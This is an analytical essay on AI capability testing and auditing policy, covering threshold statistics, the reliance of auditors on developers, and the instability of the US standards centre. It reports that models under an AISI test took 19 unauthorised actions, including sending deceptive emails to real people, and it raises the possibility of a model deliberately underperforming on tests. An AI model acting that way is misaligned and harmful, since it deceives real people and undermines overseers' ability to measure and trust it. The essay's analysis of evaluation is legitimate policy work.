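Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change the model or the software around it. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. A regulator could do the same with a capability score, for instance by requiring a new test if the developer gives the model access to new tools.

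Capability elicitation also makes the test itself more dangerous, because testers may need to switch off a model's safeguards and give it good tools to see what a determined attacker could achieve. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access with important cyber safeguards switched off. According to Nolan, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. AISI attributed the actions to a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, and is building stronger network controls. A testing body without such controls would have to choose between a risky test and one that understates the model's ability.

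### False alarms and misses near the threshold

Suppose a government reviews every model that solves at least 60 of 100 secret hacking tasks. It uses this score to estimate the share of all such tasks that a well-equipped attacker could get the model to solve. If the true share is 55% for model A and 65% for model B, only model B should be reviewed.

The standard error is about 5 points for both models. By chance, A scores at least 60 about 18% of the time, a false alarm, and B scores below 60 about 12% of the time, a miss.

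Suppose 20 models come close to the threshold in a year, 15 like A and 5 like B. Testers may also fail to bring out the models' full ability. AISI once raised a model's cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points with two weeks of extra work, so the table includes a shortfall of 10 points.

| Quality of testing | Score that leads to a review | Expected false alarms, out of 15 | Expected misses, out of 5 |
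|---|---|---|---|
| Full ability | 60 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 points too low | 60 | Below 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Full ability | 50 | 13.0 | Below 0.1 |
| 10 points too low | 50 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

In the first row, the government reviews about seven models, nearly 40% of them unnecessarily. That may be acceptable if a review takes 30 days. In the second row, it misses four of the five models it most needed to examine, and having few false alarms makes the test look better than it is.

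A longer test would make this worse. With 1,000 tasks, the random error shrinks to about 1.6 points. If poor elicitation still lowers scores by 10 points, B will score close to 55% nearly every time, and the government will catch B only about once in a thousand tests. More tasks reduce random error, but they can't correct a score that is always too low. A model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms would cause the same problem.

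If the testers have underestimated the models by 10 points, lowering the review score to 50 roughly restores the original balance. If they haven't, the government reviews 18 of the 20 models, 13 of them unnecessarily. At 30 days each, the reviews take 540 days of work, or an average of one and a half models under review at any time. The Code of Practice calls for companies to leave a safety margin for errors such as incomplete elicitation, but doesn't specify its size.

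The right margin depends on what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. A low score can reasonably trigger a short review, since a miss could put a powerful hacking tool on the market and a false alarm causes a delay of at most a few weeks. Designation in the EU brings lasting duties and possible fines, so a regulator should want stronger evidence, such as a second test with different tasks.

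### When developers test themselves

Developers have the best access to their own models and usually the most computing power to test them, but they also have an interest in the result. The Code of Practice therefore requires signatories to also use independent outside evaluators, unless the new model is similarly safe to an existing model or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

Outside evaluators still depend on the developers they assess. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. They rank audits in four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the developer provides. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the two highest levels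 aren't yet feasible. A regulator that bases a legal duty on today's audits is partly relying on information it can't independently confirm.

The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, commits each company to work with an external auditor or evaluator. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies later agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards. Two companies could also pass their audits even if their models score very differently on the same hacking test.

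### Who can run the tests

The American centre for AI standards, now called CAISSI, would be an obvious body to check developers' results. It has tested many frontier models and published comparisons based on a combined capability score. But Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention it, and its parent institute, NIST, has only a consulting role in developing the benchmark.

Days after the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The centre still published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so the instruction may not have covered Chinese models at first. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according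 to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026).

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

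More money would help, since the centre's budget is a fraction of its British counterpart's. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. The staff still do useful work. In October, they and the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their controls (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). But Congress and other governments can't learn from such guidance how capable the newest models are.

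The NSA may have the people and computers to run the classified benchmark well, but outsiders can't tell. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would have and which organisations should do the technical work. In Europe, the Commission has had the power to demand access to models since August 2026, but it needs skilled testers to use that power. Without them, it would have to decide on a designation using the provider's own scores.
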